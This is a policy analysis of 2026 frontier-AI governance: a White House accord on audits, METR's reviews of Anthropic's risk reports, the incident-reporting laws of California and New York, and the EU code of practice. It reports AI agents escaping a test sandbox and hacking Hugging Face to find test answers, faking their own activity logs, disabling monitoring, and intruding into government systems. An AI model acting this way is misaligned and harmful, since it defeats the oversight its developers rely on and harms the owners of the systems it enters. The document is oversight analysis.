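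| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External audit |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | Board committee |

The list has SpaceX where the accord had xAI, but Musk runs both companies. As of 6 December none of the dates had arrived.

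A company can meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audit, so one that begins in January could still be under way after the company has released two more models. The commitment on boards is weaker still, because a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting has kept its word even if the meeting never happens.

The dates are also in an odd order, since the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards. This could work well if companies let their auditors criticise the draft standards. But each company writes its own internal standards, so Google's auditor may be checking for something quite different from Nvidia's. The companies will also have settled their standards 12 days before the SI Force's window closes. If the government then wants stricter ones, it will have to ask the companies to revise standards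 they have just finished.

Four of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a pilot early in 2026, in which METR assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot. xAI and Nvidia did not take part and probably have more to do than these four before the end of December.

### What an external audit could establish

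Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". Anthropic's biological safeguards illustrate the scope and limits of this assessment. The company introduced its filters against bioweapons in May 2025 but left them off for about 133 million conversations with contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its risk report in August.

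An auditor with access to the logs could have found that gap much earlier, without having to judge how dangerous the models were. But if Anthropic had decided in advance that contractors didn't need the filters, the controls would have operated as intended and the auditor would have had nothing to report. To object, the auditor would need a standard from outside the company, and none exists yet, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

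The company chooses its auditor and normally pays for the audit. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside it, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A company can replace an auditor it finds too strict, and the auditor knows this. Financial auditing has the same weakness, so governments made rules about auditors' independence and set up bodies to supervise them. In AI, each company decides for itself what independence means. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's own test, which includes a requirement that the evaluator own no shares in the developer.

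The accord also does not specify how much the auditor may see. Anthropic has been generous with access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools. The company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

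Anthropic linked this arrangement to the accord, but Amodei had promised it earlier in September, in an essay that called on every other frontier company to do the same. The accord is much less demanding, since a signatory could satisfy its third layer with an evaluator who works entirely off-site.

The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require it to be shared with anyone else. Anthropic has gone further here too, agreeing that METR will publish its assessments and giving up any right to block them, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian report. Anthropic can still require cuts in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a cut was justified.

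Under the accord, no auditor can stop a release. The board committee might, since it has to make sure the company fixes what the auditors find, and a board can usually overrule its managers. How independent a committee can be varies by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who held back a model against his wishes.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

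METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for months before the accord, and its reviews are the best guide to what the third layer might produce. Each risk report is Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the August 2026 report, which covers the period up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

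Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that estimate on a series of claims. Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. The misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and the company is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. If something did go wrong, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases. The report concedes that several of these claims could be wrong, for example if Anthropic underestimates how often models recognise that they are being tested.

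METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight. They had read only the internal version of the risk report, because they began before Anthropic offered METR its new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of their conclusions.

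Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is much less reassuring than Anthropic's own version, because the next model's abilities will be less limited, even if good safeguards might carry over to it.

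The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers of the public report about this but couldn't show them the examples, so they have to take its word for it.

METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May about an earlier report's argument that no Anthropic model was close to automating research. Much of the evidence came from a survey of the company's staff. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the October review a heading that would fit both reviews: METR questions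 the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. A pass-or-fail audit would have recorded two passes and omitted METR's criticisms of the methodology, which were more useful than the verdicts.

The November reviews show how much more evaluators can learn with better access. In September METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 from outside, with some added information from a questionnaire and an interview. It judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR (2026) published this summary on 9 November and referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. That assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

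The public can't check most of the reasons for this finding. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible and even responsible, but it would apply to almost any evidence that a company's research is accelerating. METR at least had the right to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

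METR also used this access to review the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk in July was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold. It gave a different reason, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current ones. METR's review may have hastened the announcement, though Anthropic didn't credit it.

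Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems before the auditor reviews anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering records to show METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

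Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also houses some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to allow it. Anthropic likens its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those inspectors work for the regulator, and the bank can't dismiss them.

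METR has repeatedly said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was not good enough, so its reviews don't read like the work of a captive assessor. But Gyges is right about the authority. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, so nobody has seen how Anthropic would respond to a finding that stood in the way of a launch.

### Arguments over the accord

David Sacks welcomed the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord may help with this problem because a board committee would hear directly from the internal team and the auditors. Executives could still ignore a warning, but they would find it harder to keep it from the directors.

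The accord is also quick, as the companies had dates for all four layers within ten weeks, while Congress has passed no comparable law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made the principles in an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Zuckerberg presented the accord as a first step that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and Amodei called it "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thought the framework was in many ways a positive step but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

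Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, rejected the whole approach. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. An audit does not change that race, because a company that fears a rival's launch next week has as much reason to hurry as before. The accord also sets no penalty for releasing a model before the auditor has finished.

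The lack of a penalty probably won't matter much on 31 December, because hiring an auditor is similar to the Seoul promise to publish a document by a set date, which companies mostly kept. It will matter more when an auditor reports a problem that is expensive to fix. The lack of a common standard and a finishing date will also matter then, because a company can dispute the standard the auditor used or delay the report. Clayton and Cairncross could address much of this before February, without a new law, by asking each company to publish the name of its auditor, the standard the auditor is using and the date the report is due.

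## Reporting incidents and safety practices to governments

Under the accord, auditors report to a company's directors, and the company decides what to tell the government. Two American states have taken part of that decision away from companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers to report serious incidents since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will do so from 1 January 2027. SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials decided that the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

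### What a reporting rule has to settle

The hardest part of a reporting rule to write is the definition of an incident. A model can get out of its test environment and reach someone else's computers without hurting anybody, and a regulator may learn more from that near miss than from many finished safety reports. If the rule covers only deaths and enormous losses, the government hears nothing until the first disaster, but if it covers every odd thing an agent does, officials will get more reports than they can read.

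The rule also has to specify who receives the report. An emergency office can alert other agencies, but the owner of the system that the model entered usually needs to know first, so that they can change passwords and check records.

Deadlines normally run from the day the company discovers the incident, so a company that seldom searches its own records can report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline. Companies that do search can also miss incidents. Anthropic searched its hacking tests in July but missed a break-in, which it found only in August while gathering records for METR.

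A regulator can keep a developer's report confidential and still use it to sue the developer. The developer's lawyers will care at least as much about a lawsuit as about publicity.

### What California and New York require

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest class. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year count as large and have extra duties. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models internally. The company may rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

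A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model, which was compatible with the wording of its pledges but would probably break this rule today.

Under SB 53, companies write their own safety commitments, which are then legally enforceable. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, invoked this part of the law in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had released a model with high cyber risk without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own framework called for, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed the allegation.

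The act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
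- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last kind of incident can occur without harming anyone. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

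Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 and an amendment that brought it closer to California's in March 2026. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law also dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law.

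| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Incidents | The four kinds above | Largely the same definitions |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
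| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Public access to reports | None, apart from an anonymised yearly summary | Exempt from the public records law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents | No protections in the act |

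California's maximum penalty amounts to no more than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for those that don't.

The reports can be very short. Both laws require the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The insurance publisher IRMI lists these items for New York. This is enough to alert an official but far too little for another developer to learn from. California may get more from a separate requirement that large developers send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

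New York's office has an advantage because it can write rules, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

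SB 53 strongly protects the whistleblowers it covers. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. If they can show that reporting contributed to a later punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

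But the term "covered employee" includes only people whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

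Federal law has not displaced either act. A December 2025 White House order sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law that overrides the two acts. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it and to federal contract terms that strictly conflict with it. Large developers also sell to security agencies, and a secrecy clause in such a contract might prevent a company from telling California about an incident.

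### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it on its own and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May.

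At a hearing in Sacramento on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most of the definition requires death or injury, and no one had died or been hurt. KQED also reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. METR's investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving the developer. So the hack was arguably reportable under the fourth category, if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's office could reasonably conclude that it did not. But nobody has defined "materially" for this purpose, and a company that is unsure whether it has to report will be tempted to decide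 that it doesn't.

California cannot easily correct this without new legislation. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but the review does not include the definition of an incident.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. SB 1047, which OpenAI's leaders opposed, would also have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety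 plans that revived parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

Most of what the public knows about the hack comes from OpenAI and from investigators it let in voluntarily. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could look at only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the early signs in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and its response had worked, which is where a regulator with legal powers would have started.

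### How long the affected governments waited

Companies were slower to report other incidents in 2026 that involved governments' own systems. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

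In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic took about two months to detect this and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam. On 9 October Anthropic published an account of unintended actions its models had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

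By mid-October the SI Force had taken up its first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, Stan reported.

None of these incidents seems to have injured anyone, so neither state law would have required a report. A report under SB 53 would also have gone to California's emergency office, which has no duty to pass it on to Canberra or Philadelphia. Data breach laws don't fill this gap either, because they generally require the hacked organisation to report, and it can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed. In cases like these, the developer may be the only one that knows. The most useful new rule would require a developer that learns its model has entered someone else's system to tell the owner within a day or two.

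The long waits may mean only that the companies were slow to find the incidents. Agents produce huge numbers of records, and a false tip on a police website is easy to miss among them. But unless a company also gives the date on which it discovered an incident, the affected government can't tell whether the company found it late or delayed reporting it. OpenAI and Anthropic did tell the public about many of their failures, but Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

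Voluntary disclosure also makes companies that disclose more look more dangerous. In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as having disclosed such escapes, but it noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI might have had some without disclosing them. Meta disclosed an incident later that summer.

### The SI Force's warning and its reporting system

The SI Force's October warning to AI companies about "delayed notification" gave no deadline, so a company could not tell whether a week would count as delayed. It also did not define an incident.

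The reporting system that Emil Michael is building for the force may supply what the warning left out. According to Stan, it should give the government early notice of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Its scope is far broader than SB 53's, since a jailbreak can be reportable even if nobody has used it to cause harm. The system would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, and perhaps the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that officials heard about only by chance in June.

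The federal system is voluntary and has no law behind it, but California could make it enforceable for developers that choose to follow it. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard, including a guidance document, in place of the state's own reporting rules if it is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard would then satisfy California's rules, but if it failed to meet the standard, it would be violating state law and could be fined.

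Companies would still want to know what officials may do with a report. A developer could reasonably hesitate to describe its mistakes to the force, because another of the force's vice chairs runs the Federal Trade Commission, which could sue the developer over what it reports.

### Confidential reports or public ones

People describe their mistakes more fully when they don't expect punishment, which is why aviation has confidential reporting systems. With AI, secrecy also matters because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack before other companies have fixed the same flaw. California's legislature exempted reports from the public records law for a similar reason, writing that disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

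Confidential reports improve safety only if someone uses them. SB 53 lets officials share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention other developers, who could check their own systems for the same problem. Those developers will have only the state's anonymous yearly summary, which leaves out trade secrets. The first summary is due in January 2027. It will contain little if no company has filed a report, and if only one or two have, readers may be able to guess which companies they are.

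Publication would let the owners of affected systems, customers and independent researchers see what happened, and it would show whether officials had acted on what they knew. Penalties matter because a company may otherwise decide it is better off staying quiet. This is a concern with frontier developers because they are few, compete closely and in some cases sell shares to the public. If a rule relied on goodwill alone, the result would be much like 2026, when some companies published long reports and others published nothing.

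The two approaches conflict less if the law penalizes companies for hiding an incident but not for having one. A developer could send a confidential notice within days and publish a fuller account once it has repaired the flaw. The law would penalize companies that report late, leave out important facts or never report. The penalties would need to be far larger than $1 million to deter a company of OpenAI's size.

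Someone would also have to check that the reports were complete. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. New York may go further, since a proposed second version of its RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). An auditor with access to a company's logs could look for incidents the company had failed to report.

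### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls this a public nuisance, a legal claim used by states against conduct that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could cost the company much more than the penalties in SB 53. His office began investigating after the hack, which it now calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

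OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the hack, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

Some of the evidence in the complaint comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to Boone, Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Researchers want companies to publish this kind of material, but a lawyer at a rival developer could read the complaint as a reason to publish less of it.

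No one has yet measured whether the suit has made companies less willing to report incidents, and the threat of a suit can also encourage them to report. Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public as well as endangering it, so a company that advertises its safety while concealing a failure would add to its liability. The Hugging Face hack could hardly have been kept quiet anyway, because the victim had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit.

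The suit is more likely to discourage reports of incidents that no outsider would notice, such as an agent inside the company switching off its own monitoring. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public, but it doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it, so a confidential channel would not remove the fear of a suit under the present law. Legislators could bar the use of a prompt and honest report as evidence but still let prosecutors build a case from the company's logs, emails and witnesses.

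## The European code of practice, drafted with developers under a law

California lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then holds the developer to it. The European Union instead wrote broad, binding duties into the AI Act, then invited developers, academics and campaigners to help draft a single voluntary code explaining how to meet them.

### Which models the law covers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights as the risks these providers must address.

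Under *Article 51* of the act, which the European Commission publishes online, a model can fall into this class in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", meaning roughly that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers often estimate this figure as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would come to about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. A provider that contests the presumption has to base its case on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European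 Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

The threshold was meant for very few companies. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the number of developers with such models at "a handful". The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. But in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or add tests based on capability. The act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In late July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

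### Drafting with a thousand participants

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, small businesses, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups.

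The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Participants commented in writing and had less than three weeks, until 30 March, to respond to the third draft. The experts were supposed to finish in May but delivered the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. A practical reason was that providers know best whether their staff could run a proposed test before a launch. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that the workshops gave the largest companies privileged access. Most other participants were limited to large online meetings and written comments.

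The code's treatment of discrimination changed with each draft. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, next to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The second narrowed it to illegal discrimination. The third moved it to a list of further risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. As a compromise, the final text leaves discrimination out of the four risks that every signatory must assess, but requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, when they look for other risks.

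The change has a technical explanation. Under the act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can reject job applicants unfairly. Critics instead blamed lobbying by the large developers, which wanted a lighter code. The definition predates the drafting, so it can't by itself explain why discrimination was on the list in December but not in March. The chairs may have read the definition more carefully the third time, but they did so after months of complaints from companies.

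The companies did not get everything they asked for. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to the external risk assessments in the third draft, but the final text still requires external evaluation.

### The safety chapter, step by step

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, which contains ten commitments, is only for providers whose models have systemic risk.

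A signatory first writes a safety framework, an idea companies had already accepted in Seoul. Under the code, the framework must also set out who is responsible for managing the risks and estimate when the company will have a model that passes the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. These forecasts could give officials months of warning. The company has to complete the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it.

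The company then identifies the risks. It always has to assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

For each risk, the company works out how harm could come about, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability range or a word such as "moderate". Evaluators have to elicit at least as much of the model's capability as a likely attacker could, and use methods that reduce the chance of the model deliberately underperforming. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

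Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

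This resembles the Seoul promise to stop, which several companies have since made conditional on what their competitors do. The chapter's rules on acceptance have no exception for competitors' actions. A signatory writes its own tiers, as in Seoul, but it must justify them to the AI Office, and pointing to rivals that are going ahead would be a poor argument that a model is safe.

The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The company can filter training data, monitor what users ask, train the model to refuse, or release it first to a small group. Under the security commitment, the company must protect the model's weights against insiders, other attackers it expects, and an outside team comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to 1 million euros to spend on the operation. A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than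 one anybody can download, because a thief would gain little.

### External evaluation and the report

Outside evaluators must also assess the model for each of these risks. They can't be financially dependent on the company or under its control, a stricter condition than anything in the White House accord. The company must give them enough time, information and computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

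The external evaluation requirement has two exceptions. A company can skip the evaluation if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that already counts as safe. It can also skip it if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The code suggests searching through a public call open for 20 business days. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, so the second exception was probably necessary in 2025, but it also gives companies little reason to help more evaluators get started.

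After releasing a model, a company must give outside researchers free access to the most capable version on the market, unless the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe. The company may not sue or otherwise retaliate against researchers who follow its rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

By the day the model goes on the market, the company has to send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, so officials can check how the model behaved. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months.

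The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the launch. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. If officials find a serious flaw, people may already have been using the model for weeks. The report could also have gaps, because a company may redact what US national security law requires it to withhold, and US agencies now test these models in classified settings.

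The public sees much less, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. California has a firmer rule, which requires companies to publish a summary with each new model.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

The act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets the deadline in days, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

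| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

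A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was responsible. It updates officials at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then sends a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should somewhat ease companies' legal concerns about reporting.

Unlike California's law, the code requires developers to report a serious hack even if nobody was hurt. They get twice as long to report a death as a hack, probably because an attacker or an escaped model can do further damage within hours, while establishing whether a chatbot contributed to a death may take days.

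The five-day deadline for hacks is less clear in law than the table suggests. The act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. It does not mention hacking as such, and the code gives the act's definitions precedence over its own. A company could therefore argue that the deadline applies only if a hack also causes one of the harms listed in the act.

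OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. But a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems" after a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

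### Who signed and what they gained

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign in August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, still including all of these large developers. The list did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

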